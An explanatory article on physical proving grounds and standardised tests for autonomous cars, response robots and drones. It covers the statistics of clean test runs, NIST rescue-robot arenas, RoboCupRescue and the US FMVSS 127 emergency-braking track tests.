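# Physical proving grounds and closed test facilities for autonomous vehicles, drones and robots

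## What closed test facilities are and what a passed test shows

A closed test facility is a site, shut to the public, where engineers physically test autonomous systems. They test driverless cars and trucks on tracks, ground robots in arenas, and drones at ranges. Car makers have had private tracks since the 1920s, mostly to find out what breaks. Such sites now have a second use, because regulators and buyers want evidence that software can drive or fly among people with no human in charge. A passed test is stronger evidence when it includes many runs and when those runs closely resemble the work the machine will do.

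### Tracks, arenas and ranges

A test track is a private road or a small network of them. Penn State University runs a fairly simple one, a one-mile oval. The Larson Transportation Institute's *Application for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds* (2016) begins its list of what the oval offers for automated vehicles with the staff's ability to keep everyone else out and to change the road. They can alter its markings, signs and signals, and in winter they can wet or ice its surface. A car can therefore be tested with wrong lane markings, or none at all, without endangering the public.

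Newer tracks add mock streets. The Pingshan ground in Shenzhen covers about 43 hectares, according to *这座试验场，让“聪明的车”开上“智慧的路”* (People's Daily Online, 2026). It has a 2.4-kilometre high-speed road, a city district with junctions and traffic lights, and sections for rain, fog, tunnels and gravel. Operators can dim the street lamps to simulate different night-time conditions and mark lanes in the patterns used in different countries.

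Precise positioning matters nearly as much as the road. Ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres. A base station at a surveyed spot on the site continuously measures this error and broadcasts corrections, which in the best systems reduce it to centimetres. Engineers can then compare the measured positions of the car and the pedestrian dummy with the data from the car's own sensors. Penn State also has a mapping vehicle with laser scanners, which records the true positions of the lane markings so that researchers can check how well a car's camera detected them.

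Testers use soft targets in any test that may end in a collision. These are dummy cars, cyclists and pedestrians that a vehicle can hit without being damaged, with skins that look real to cameras and radar. Many ride on a robotic platform, a flat steerable sled that is low enough for a car to drive over and follows a programmed path timed to the approaching vehicle. If the vehicle fails to stop, it knocks the foam dummy apart, and the crew rebuilds it and repeats the test.

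This equipment lets testers turn a scenario into a test case. A scenario is a type of situation, such as another car cutting in. A test case is a scenario with specific values, such as the other car cutting in 12 metres ahead and 20 km/h slower.

Robot arenas are smaller and often indoors. They use obstacles of standard dimensions, such as ramps, stairs, gaps and fields of uneven blocks, so that other laboratories can build the same course and compare scores. A drone range is a block of airspace where the operator tracks aircraft by radar or radio and keeps the ground below clear of bystanders. Small drones also fly in netted enclosures, where cameras measure their motion and fans create gusts. Test crews on outdoor ranges can't control the wind, so they wait for the weather they need.

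### Beside simulation and the public road

Developers of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving within stated conditions, also test in simulation and on public roads. In *Paving the Way for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Maddox (2017) clearly explained to the US Senate how these two methods and track testing fit together. John Maddox then headed the American Center for Mobility, a track in Michigan, so he had a stake in track testing, but he acknowledged many of its limits.

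In simulation, the developer controls everything and can run millions of variations, but the simulation misses anything the programmers left out or modelled badly, such as the way radar scatters off a wet barrier or the grip of a particular tyre on a particular patch of asphalt. On a track, the car, its sensors, its brakes and the rain are all physical, and the crew can repeat a dangerous moment as often as it likes. However, the other road users are few, and they are dummies and hired drivers following a script. Maddox told the senators that a track "can never accommodate all scenarios". Public roads have real strangers and produce scenarios that nobody thought of, but the same scenario rarely occurs twice.

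So developers move back and forth between simulation, track and road. They use simulation results to choose which cases to try first on the track, and good track results give them enough confidence to test on the road. When something unexpected happens on the road, they recreate it in simulation and on the track. Some work combines simulation with physical testing. Penn State researchers, for example, have been writing software that puts a live vehicle among simulated traffic.

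The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a test setting and how it behaves in use. Both simulations and tracks have one, and even people who run tracks accept this. In *Mcity ABC Test*, Peng and McCarthy (2019) proposed a thorough track-based procedure but said that automated vehicles must eventually drive on public highways, especially in the early years, when most of the traffic around them has human drivers.

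### From pothole lanes to ten official proving grounds

The older tracks were used to test cars' machinery. One near Burlington, Wisconsin, belonged to the car maker American Motors until Chrysler bought the company and closed the site. MGA Research, a testing firm, took it over in 1988. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Wisconsin AV Proving Grounds* (2016) lists the site's pothole lane, cobblestone lane, lane that twists the car's body, and pit for soaking the brakes. A human drove the car, and other traffic would have interfered with the tests.

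Testing how well a vehicle drives itself requires traffic. In November 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held its Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. Driverless cars had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic rules and dealing with both one another and human-driven cars. Eleven teams started the final and six finished. In 2015 the University of Michigan opened Mcity, a mock town for testing automated and connected vehicles, which has since developed its own driving test.

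The federal government then tried to form a network of such places. In November 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) invited sites to apply to become official proving grounds. Applicants had to name a safety officer, who would meet quarterly with those from the other sites, and commit to sharing safety data. Designated sites would join what the Department called a Community of Practice but would receive no funding. Sites did not have to be closed, so cities, highway corridors and campuses could also apply. The Wisconsin bid proposed testing in stages, first at the Burlington track and a race circuit, then on a private campus, and finally on the streets of Madison and the state highways.

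Sixty-four applicants replied within a month. On January 19, 2017, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx's last day in office (Fortune, 2017), the U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) named ten of them. The ten included Penn State with the city of Pittsburgh, the Army's Aberdeen Test Center, the American Center for Mobility, the GoMentum Station track in California, the Wisconsin group and the North Carolina Turnpike Authority.

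The solicitation prescribed no test and set no pass mark, so the title was not a kind of accreditation. A car gained no legal standing by performing well at a designated site.

Maddox, whose site was one of the ten, called the program critical infrastructure and asked Congress to fund it, but the program came to almost nothing. The U.S. Department of Transportation later told Congress, in *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds*, that none of the ten sites had signed a data-sharing agreement or passed on any test data. It added that the designations had no basis in legislation and had affected no decision, and that it could not justify why some sites had won and others had lost. The report came from a new administration that plainly preferred to leave the field to private investment, but its statement that no data arrived is specific. The Department withdrew recognition of the sites in its AV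 3.0 policy, saying that it did not want to "pick winners and losers" (quoted in ITS Digest's *USDOT Releases AV 3.0*). The University of Iowa's driving simulator lost its designation less than two years after the award, as Innovation Iowa reported in *Coralville driving simulator loses national designation* (2018).

The sites themselves kept operating. The American Center for Mobility logged 5,596 test hours in 2025, according to *At 10 Years Old, American Center for Mobility Is a Proving Ground* (2026) by Ann Arbor SPARK, one of its founding partners. Most of the center's customers and their programs are confidential, which probably explains a good part of the failure, since firms that pay for track time have little reason to publish what happened there. The sites also do not share a method. *The PennSTART Safety Standards Project* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) compared three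 of them and found that Mcity used its own testing method, while GoMentum Station and the American Center for Mobility worked to established industry standards.

### What a regulator does with the result

A track result has legal weight only where some rule gives it a place, and car regulators follow two main systems.

European countries use type approval, in which an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. A type that fails the track test cannot be sold.

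The United States uses self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards but does not approve vehicles. The manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the standards, and NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards, following the test procedures in the standards. A manufacturer can certify a vehicle on other grounds and does not even have to build one that can undergo those procedures, but NHTSA may later test the vehicle on a track.

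Both systems work well for brakes or headlamps, where a few measurements are enough. Driving in traffic is harder to assess, and regulators have increasingly turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is designed to work. For example, a maker might claim that its robotaxi yields to pedestrians on unlit streets at up to 50 km/h, and support this with 100,000 simulated crossings, 200 track runs to check that the simulator predicts braking correctly, and road data on how often people cross in the dark. No single item is enough to support the claim, and an assessor can challenge any of them or the reasoning that connects them.

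The first worldwide rules for driverless systems take this form. A United Nations forum adopted them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes how track tests, real-world tests and simulation together support the safety case, with no numerical performance threshold. Authorities may call for demonstrations or further tests of their own. Testing that an authority runs or witnesses to check the maker's evidence is called confirmatory testing.

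American officials seem to want something firmer. NHTSA plans standards built on "behavioral competencies", each with a test to measure it. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). A manufacturer can be certain that its car passed a fixed test, but whether the car is reliable in traffic is a statistical question.

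### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose a system gets through some encounter with probability R, the same on every run, and that no run influences another. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. A mediocre system can get lucky, and R^n measures how lucky it would have to be. The tester picks a level of confidence C, commonly 95%. If all n runs succeed and

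R^n ≤ 1 − C

then a system with reliability R or worse would have produced such a clean record at most 5% of the time. The tester may then say that the runs show reliability R with confidence C. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

To show at 95% confidence that a car fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 cut-ins, R is set to 0.999. Dividing ln 0.05 (−2.9957) by ln 0.999 (−0.0010005) gives 2,994.2, so the car needs 2,995 cut-ins without a failure. For small failure rates, the result is very close to 3 divided by the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

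| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs at 80% confidence | Clean runs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 29,956 |

The runs in the upper rows would take a few days, and the repetition thresholds that the US standards institute NIST sets for rescue robots fall in those rows. The lower rows would take much longer. Assuming ten minutes per run, including resetting, 2,995 runs would take about 500 hours for one type of encounter. The Pingshan ground has more than 200 test scenarios, and testing 200 of them to that standard would take some 100,000 hours, about 18 times the total hours the American Center for Mobility logged in 2025.

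The 95% means that a car with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the test one time in twenty, not that the tested car is 95% likely to meet the claim. Even a car that fails only once in 10,000 cut-ins, ten times better than the claim, would fail at least once in 2,995 runs about a quarter of the time. Testers can plan for that by allowing one failure, which raises the requirement to roughly 4,740 runs. They cannot restart the count after each failure until they get a series without one, because almost any system will produce such a series with enough attempts.

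The same reasoning applies to crashes per mile. If crashes happen at a steady average rate λ, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when λm reaches about 3. To show a rate below 3 crashes per million miles, a fleet has to drive about a million miles without a crash.

No track produces that much mileage. People's Daily Online reported that the Pingshan ground has hosted more than 16,200 vehicle sessions for over 50 brands since it opened, and that the vehicles have driven about 189,000 km (117,000 miles) in total. That is under 12 km a session. Much of this driving was not driverless. In the emergency-braking test, for example, a human keeps a foot on the accelerator while the system brakes. Even if a single ADS had driven every mile without a crash, the record would show, at 95% confidence, only that its crash rate was below about 26 per million miles. Police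 in the United States record roughly 2 crashes per million miles for human drivers.

Deaths are far rarer than crashes, so measuring their rate takes many more miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven somewhat over a million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through driving alone before putting them on sale, and their paper became a standard argument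 for adding simulation and track tests to road miles. Track tests avoid the need for so many miles only because they measure failures per encounter instead of deaths per mile.

All these figures rest on three assumptions, each of them doubtful in practice. The first is that the software stays the same. A count of clean runs applies to only one version, so strictly speaking an update resets it to zero. Developers who update every few weeks can rerun a sample of cases and argue that the change did not affect the others, but that is an engineering argument that the formula does not support.

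The runs must also be independent. Three hundred approaches to the same dummy on the same afternoon count for far fewer than 300 independent runs, because they share the same sunlight, tyres and sensor calibration. For example, if low sun blinds the camera, a test that finishes at three o'clock will miss a fault that could make every run after four fail.

The hardest condition to meet is that test cases must occur in the same proportions as encounters in real use. To claim that a car fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 cut-ins on the motorway, testers would have to draw gaps and speeds in the proportions that motorway drivers produce, which takes a great deal of road data. At most tracks, engineers instead pick hard cases because these expose faults sooner, so the pass rate is not an estimate of any rate on the road. Random drawing also doesn't help with conditions the track cannot reproduce. Completing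 2,995 clean runs with a foam pedestrian on dry asphalt at noon shows only how the system handles that target in those conditions. Testers can find out how much the track leaves out only by comparing the same system on the track and on the road.

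## Search-and-rescue robots: the NIST test arenas

Robots that search collapsed buildings or inspect suspected bombs need fewer test runs than cars do. They mostly work one at a time, with a person steering by camera, and a robot that fails one attempt in five may still be worth using where it would be dangerous to send a firefighter. A buyer can therefore learn something useful from ten to thirty runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, has led the development of more than 50 tests that use about that many runs.

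The need for testing became plain after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Tom Haus, a Los Angeles fire captain, watched robots fail to cross the rubble of the twin towers, according to *Adam Jacoff*, a Service to America Medals profile of the engineer who leads the NIST team. At other incidents, Philip Mattson of the Department of Homeland Security had seen people arrive with robots, but the responders did not know what the machines could do or how to use them.

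### Turning rubble into plywood

To develop a test, NIST first holds workshops in which responders describe a mission and engineers break it into elementary tasks. Each task becomes a test. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, each test has four parts: an apparatus that anyone can build cheaply, a script for the operator, a number that measures success, and a definition of a fault. Responders and robot makers then try out the test together. Finally, the subcommittee on response robots (E54.09) at ASTM International, a standards body, votes on the finished method.

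Other laboratories will copy a course only if they can afford it. NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022) describes stepfields, beds of blocks of uneven height that date from 2003, as the most expensive test the team builds. The team said it needed something easier and was considering stacked pallets and plastic crates. A raised version of the ramp terrain had already proved too hard to make, and it did not challenge robots as the designers intended.

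Most of the apparatus comes in three widths. Lanes 120 cm wide represent fairly open ground, 60 cm lanes represent houses, bus aisles and the gaps between parked cars, and 30 cm lanes are for robots that enter a collapsed building through a hole. The main families of test are these:

| Ability | Typical apparatus | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring | Flat lane with a 24-metre line to straddle, or parallel rails | Laps without leaving the line or rails |
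| Mobility | Ramps, gravel, sand, stairs, hurdles | Crossings without a fault |
| Dexterity | Objects at set heights and angles | Successful inspections, touches, turns and extractions |
| Sensing | Printed rings with gaps from 10.3 mm down to 0.3 mm | Smallest gap the operator can read on the screen |
| Radio | Sites with and without a clear line of sight | Distance at which control still works |
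| Mapping | Maze with markers on both sides of its walls | Completeness and accuracy of the robot's map |

The designers made the mapping test very cheap to build. The crew bends plastic sign panels into half-cylinders and hangs them in pairs, one on each side of a wall. Each pair forms a circle on a good map, but the halves don't line up if the robot lost track of its position while getting from one side to the other. NIST's *Search Tasks in Labyrinths, Mazes, and Scenarios* (2022) lists the cost of panels for 20 half-cylinders as $180, plus some wood.

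### One ground test from set-up to score

In a typical mobility test, the robot crosses a field of tilted boards. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Continuous Pitch/Roll Ramp* (2020) gives the details.

The crew first chooses a clearance, the narrowest gap on the route, to match the places where the robot will work. All other dimensions scale with it. For a clearance of 120 cm, the lane is 2.4 metres wide and at least 7.2 metres long, and square ramps 60 cm across fill it. The ramps slope at 15 degrees and form peaks and valleys that tip the robot forwards, backwards and sideways. Two barriers mark the route, which is either a figure of eight that the robot drives forwards throughout or a zigzag with the return leg in reverse.

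Next the crew photographs the robot and records its configuration, including its weight, tracks or wheels, arm, radio and control unit. The robot must keep this configuration for every relevant test, usually 20 or more, according to NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, a set of slides from about 2016. The rule exposes trade-offs because the maker cannot remove parts between tests. A heavy arm that turns valves well, for example, may also topple the robot on the stairs. Any change to the configuration during a trial invalidates the trial.

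The operator sits where they can't see or hear the robot and steers it using its cameras, as they would at a real incident. When a test is meant to assess the robot, the manufacturer supplies an expert operator, so the score reflects what the robot can do when operated well.

A repetition counts each time the robot completes the route and crosses the lane's centre line without a fault. A fault occurs when the robot leaves the apparatus, or hits it so hard that someone has to repair or reset it. Any help to the robot or the operator is also a fault, even a shouted warning. The crew may attach a safety rope to save the robot from a damaging fall, but tightening the rope counts as a fault. A full trial has 10 to 30 repetitions and takes about a minute per repetition.

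The trial is scored, in order of importance, on the number of successful repetitions, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the speed. A robot that makes 20 attempts in 25 minutes with one fault scores 19 points, with 95% reliability and 0.76 successes a minute. Scores are not comparable between lanes of different widths or between the two routes.

### Ten clean runs, or three faults in thirty

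NIST usually aims to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. The score form for a speed test in NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) gives three ways to get there: 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one, or 30 with three. The rule for clean runs covers only the first. When some runs fail, the tester needs the binomial formula. With n repetitions, k faults and a claimed reliability R, the confidence is

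C = 1 − Σ (n choose i) × (1 − R)^i × R^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k

The sum is the chance that a robot with reliability of exactly R would do at least this well by luck. For example, suppose a test of 20 repetitions has one fault. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time completes all 20 without a fault with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%. It has exactly one fault with probability 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19, or 5.8%. The total, calculated from the unrounded values, is 6.9%, so the confidence is about 93%.

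| Repetitions | Faults | Chance that an 80% robot does this well | Confidence | Confidence with one more fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.7% | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 1 | 6.9% | 93% | 79% |
| 30 | 3 | 12.3% | 88% | 74% |

All three thresholds give more than the stated 80% confidence, but one more fault would bring any of them below it. Shorter trials of 8 repetitions with no faults, 14 with one or 27 with three would also be enough. The thresholds may use round numbers only because they are easier to run.

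Another possible reason for the margin is that a robot may get more than one chance to pass. NIST describes trials as running to 10, 20 or 30 repetitions "depending on the number of failures". If that means a robot that faults in its first 10 can continue to 20 and then 30, it has three chances. A robot with an 80% success rate would then have a 19.5% chance of passing at one of the three points, so the confidence in the whole procedure is 80.5%. This is almost exactly the 80% on the label, though NIST may not have chosen the numbers for this reason.

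The standard is still modest, since a robot that passes may fail one time in five. A robot that fails one time in ten would pass the extended trial about 70% of the time. Test sponsors may set a stricter standard where a failure would have worse consequences.

### Drones over buckets

The small-drone tests use the same approach for flying, and their main equipment is plastic buckets. The crew sets out a launch platform and a row of white buckets on stands, some pointing straight up and others at an angle. Each bucket has a black ring around the inside of its bottom. The drone's video shows the whole ring only when the drone is in the right place and its camera points straight into the bucket, so the crew can check the drone's position from the video without tracking equipment.

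The distance between stands, commonly 10, 20 or 30 feet, also sets the flying heights, which are one and two times that distance. NIST's *Maneuvering (MAN 1-5) and Payload Functionality (PAY 1-5) Quick Start Guide* contains five flight paths for the lane. In the simplest, called Position, the pilot goes through these steps:

1. Take off, hover over the first stand, and turn a full circle to the right and then to the left.
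2. Climb to double height and come back down.
3. Fly forward to the second stand and backward to the first.
4. Fly forward to the second stand again, turn around, fly to the platform, turn around and land.

Along the way, the pilot lines up the camera with 18 targets for one point each, and an accurate landing earns two more, for a total of 20. A second version also tests how much detail the camera can make out. Each target carries five C-shaped rings of decreasing size, and the pilot reports which way each gap faces, for up to 100 points. The other four paths involve flying sideways, circling an object, inspecting it closely from all sides, and flying fast along a line or delivering a payload. As in the ground tests, the tester records faults and time as well as points.

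The score reflects the combined performance of the drone and the pilot. A fire department comparing pilots therefore has to test them all on the same aircraft, and one comparing aircraft needs equally good pilots. Permission to fly comes from aviation regulators, not from a high score.

### A standard test is not a standard robot

NIST distinguishes a standard test method, which is only an agreed way to measure, from a standard robot, which would have to meet a specification for size, shape and abilities. Standard robots could be cheaper and easier to use together, but the specification could also hold back new designs. The ramp test measures a robot's repetitions and speed. ASTM lets each group of users decide how many repetitions are enough, and no authority issues a certificate.

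*Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, a NIST guide for purchasers, describes a database that helps buyers decide how strict their requirements should be. A buyer enters the abilities a mission needs and sees which robots have demonstrated all of them. Strict requirements may leave almost no robots on the list, and relaxing a single threshold can bring several back. Buyers can therefore avoid writing a specification that no robot on the market meets.

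Bomb squads were early users of the tests. In 2007, squads in the Washington area held a competition based on an early version and used the data for a $1 million joint purchase, according to Mobility Engineering's *Using Standardized Test Methods to Develop Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. They chose one large model and one small one so that neighbouring squads could operate each other's robots. The national board of bomb squad commanders later asked NIST for tests suited to its missions, and a working group of technicians produced 30 tests. By about 2016, 110 of the country's 466 squads had asked for test facilities. By NIST's count, military and civilian buyers have used the ground tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots for soldiers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams.

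Many users now test operators more than machines. More than 250 bomb technicians have practised on the tests for ground robots, which score each technician as a percentage of the result set by the maker's expert. Fire departments in Los Angeles, New York and Austin, among others, helped to develop the drone tests. The drone tests also support NFPA 2400, a fire-service standard for drone programs that requires pilots to demonstrate control of the aircraft. On NIST's example scale, a pilot who reaches 80% of the expert's score is "proficient", but each department may set a different threshold.

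This shows that buyers find the tests useful. Most of the figures come from NIST, though, and the amount spent on a robot doesn't show how well it worked afterwards.

### RoboCupRescue as a trial run for the tests

New test apparatus gets much of its first heavy use at RoboCupRescue, an annual university competition that Adam Jacoff of NIST co-founded. At Nagoya in 2017 the organisers set up more than 35 ground and aerial tests and ran almost 500 trials in four days, according to NIST's *Project Report on RoboCupRescue, Nagoya, Japan* (2017). They managed this by training team members to judge one another's trials. Running so many kinds of robot on the same course soon reveals which obstacles are poorly designed. The teams also learn how to run the tests.

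The equipment also stays in use. The Japanese hosts planned to move the Nagoya apparatus to a new robot test field in Fukushima. After the NIST team returned home, the Washington transit police bomb squad came to train on the same tests with two newly purchased robots, one of them an award winner from the 2006 competition about a decade earlier.

The 2026 event in Incheon, South Korea, added an optional challenge that simulates the poor radio links often found inside damaged buildings. A device between operator and robot imposes the same impairment on every team that accepts. RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2026D* (2026) sets the worst case at 5 megabits per second, with 10% of data packets lost and a delay of 100 milliseconds. Teams earn bonus points for working under these conditions. TU Dortmund's *Radio Degradation Challenge powered by ComNets at the RoboCup Rescue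 World Open* (2026) reported that 11 of the 23 teams accepted, including all of the top three.

### Whether separate skills add up to a mission

A robot that does well on every lane could still fail in a real building. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) distinguishes benchmarks for a single function from benchmarks for a whole task that an integrated robot must complete. Most of the NIST tests are closer to single-function benchmarks.

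Suppose a mission requires a robot to cross gravel, climb stairs, open a door, find a leaking pipe and turn a valve. If it does each with 80% reliability and the failures are independent, it will complete the mission about one time in three (0.8^5). To complete 80% of missions, it would need nearly 96% reliability at each task, and showing that with 80% confidence would take 37 repetitions per test without a failure, more than the longest standard trial allows. This calculation underestimates the completion rate if an operator can back up and try again, and overestimates it if early damage makes later tasks harder, such as when a track bends on the gravel and then slips on the stairs.

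Another difficulty is that plywood ramps do not shift, collapse or fill the air with dust, as real rubble can. Operators can also practise on the ramps, and NIST wants them to, because its tests "are not intended to surprise anybody". That is sensible for a measurement, but operators at a collapsed building will face conditions they could not rehearse.

NIST builds up from single tests in stages. Once a robot and its operator can do the individual tasks, the crew joins several into a fixed sequence, and then places the same targets in a mock mission, which NIST calls a scenario. In a car inspection, for example, the crew puts 20 targets on the roof, at the number plates, behind the windows and on the seats, and scores the drone out of 100, as in the lane. RoboCupRescue follows the first part of this plan. Teams repeat single lanes in the early rounds, and in the semi-finals they must complete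 every lane in a sequence before repeating any.

Sequences handle the arithmetic fairly well because the tester counts successes over the whole chain. Mock missions are closer to real work, but light, weather and radio conditions vary, so scores from different sites are harder to compare than scores from the lanes. NIST's slides allow 60 to 90 minutes for each mission, so even ten repetitions would take 10 to 15 hours. The slides compare the basic tests to a golf driving range and present them as preparation for mission training, not a replacement for it.

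Elsewhere NIST goes further and says that repeated trials establish confidence in what a robot "can and cannot be expected to do in the field". No published study seems to have tested this by comparing robots' scores with their records on real calls. Such a study would be difficult, since squads use robots in very different situations and operators vary in skill, but bomb squads that own the same model could at least pool their records of failures. The available evidence is testimony, such as a NATO bomb-disposal team leader's statement that the NIST team's work had saved his life many times. Without that comparison, a bad score is probably more informative than a good one. A robot that cannot climb the arena's stairs is unlikely to manage a damaged staircase, but one that climbs them thirty times may still fail on a damaged one.

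### Robots without a driver

These tests were developed for remotely controlled robots, and the published standards are still written with remote control in mind. ASTM International's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* lists 24 active standards, some revised in 2025, and none has autonomy in its title. Only one is specifically for drones, and it measures endurance. The bucket lanes were still drafts on that list, although fire departments already train on them. The subcommittee has since added ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2026), which tests how well a robot's arm can rotate objects. It too describes a robot whose remote operator controls all functions, and treats autonomous behaviour as something that may improve the result.

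A robot that drives itself can take the same tests, and the score will show whether it did the task. Tests for weaknesses particular to autonomy are less mature. NIST has prototypes, including a path of stacked pallets with drops at the edges and doorways only 20% wider than the robot. NIST noted that the pallets are not much of a challenge for a robot with a human driver. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell have gone further with drones. Their *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), written for the US Army, covers flight indoors and underground without satellite navigation, and testers can use real buildings or wooden test bays. Their *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2022) describes more than 230 tests of eight small drones, including tests of obstacle avoidance, navigation and autonomy.

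RoboCupRescue now does the most to encourage autonomy. In 2026 a robot earned 1 point for crossing a lane under remote control and 15 for crossing it with the operator's hands off the controls. Robots had to do all their computing on board so that they could continue if they lost their radio link. But teams could map every part of the arena beforehand except the maze, whereas rescuers could not map a collapsed building in advance. A robot also needed only six autonomous crossings out of a possible 30 to qualify for the autonomous mobility award.

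Makers of walking and humanoid robots may also want these tests. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, presented the E54.09 tests for mobility, dexterity, sensors, endurance and mapping as applicable to humanoids. Under ASTM International's ramp standard, the crew must keep the robot's weight, tracks, arm and radio unchanged but may disregard subtle software changes because they are hard to track. That rule is reasonable while a person drives the robot, but it will need to change if walking and humanoid robots arrive with more autonomy. An autonomous robot could keep its old score and configuration name after an update that changed how it drives.

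## Automatic emergency braking: track tests in US law and safety ratings

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects a vehicle or person ahead with a camera, radar or both, and brakes if the driver does not. Researchers can compare its track test results with real crashes, because millions of cars have it and police file reports on their crashes. Nobody has yet compared rescue robots' test scores with real call-outs. AEB is close to the best case for a track test, because it performs only one task and a human does the driving.

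### One run in the dark

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, describes its tests closely enough to follow one from start to finish. In one of them an adult pedestrian crosses from the right at night, and the tester may choose any approach speed from 10 to 60 km/h. Under the rule's text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a run at 60 km/h goes like this:

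1. The crew waits for a dry, clear night with little wind. Apart from the car's own headlamps, no more than 0.2 lux may fall on the road, which is about the light of a full moon.
2. They aim the headlamps as the manufacturer instructs, warm the brakes, and drive the car for at least a minute.
3. They place a soft target, an adult mannequin with moving legs, four metres to the right of the car's path. Nothing else may stand within 7.4 metres of the path on either side.
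4. The driver approaches at 60 km/h. From four seconds before the crossing point, 66.7 metres away, the driver must hold the speed to within 1.6 km/h and the line to within 0.3 metres.
5. The mannequin starts across at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the car's front would hit it if nothing braked.
6. When the car gives a warning or brakes, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second and leaves the brake pedal alone.
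7. The run ends when the car stops, the mannequin leaves its path, or the car hits it. Any contact is a failure, however gentle.

The crew runs separate tests with the headlights on low beam and on high beam. The rule requires the car to pass every run that NHTSA, the US regulator, chooses to make.

Speed makes this much harder. A car braking from speed v at deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 0.9 g, a very hard stop on dry asphalt, that is about 7 metres from 40 km/h, 16 metres from 60 km/h and 28 metres from 80 km/h. At 60 km/h the car also travels nearly 17 metres for each second before braking begins. At night the system has to recognise the pedestrian from that far away by headlamp light.

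### The rest of FMVSS 127

Congress ordered an automatic emergency braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024. It covers new cars, vans and pickups up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). Manufacturers must comply from September 1, 2029, though small manufacturers get another year. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to a law firm's account, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

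| Situation | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80, or 70–100 with partial braking by a robot | Day |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 with partial braking by a robot | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead starts to brake | 50 or 80, with and without partial braking | Day |
| Adult crosses from the right | 10–60 | Day and night |
| Adult crosses from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
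| Child steps out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult stands in the lane | 10–55 | Day and night |
| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 | Day and night |

Two more tests check for unnecessary braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. In both tests, the system must keep any braking it adds to the driver's below 0.25 g.

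AEB must also work at speeds of up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians, but no track test measures its performance at those limits.

The tester may pick any speed in a range, so a manufacturer can't tune the system to one or two known cases. The United States relies on self-certification, so NHTSA may never test a particular model. If it does, a few clean runs will prove little. By the formula for clean runs, a single success shows with 95% confidence only that the system succeeds more than 5% of the time. The rule is strong because of the consequences of a single failure. A car that avoids the mannequin 99% of the time still has a 26% chance of hitting it at least once in 30 runs, so a careful manufacturer will want to do far better than 99% before certifying.

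### Objections from the car makers

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car makers' main US trade group, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. NHTSA rejected most of their requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

The Alliance argued that existing cars could not meet a no-contact rule. In NHTSA's research on 2023 models, only one car avoided the lead vehicle at every speed and in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test. In pedestrian tests in the dark at 65 km/h, no car avoided contact on every run. NHTSA replied that the law allows it to require advances in technology, and that the best-performing car cost less than the market average although it was not designed to meet the rule. It also cited tests by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS),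 in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h on every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in 2024.

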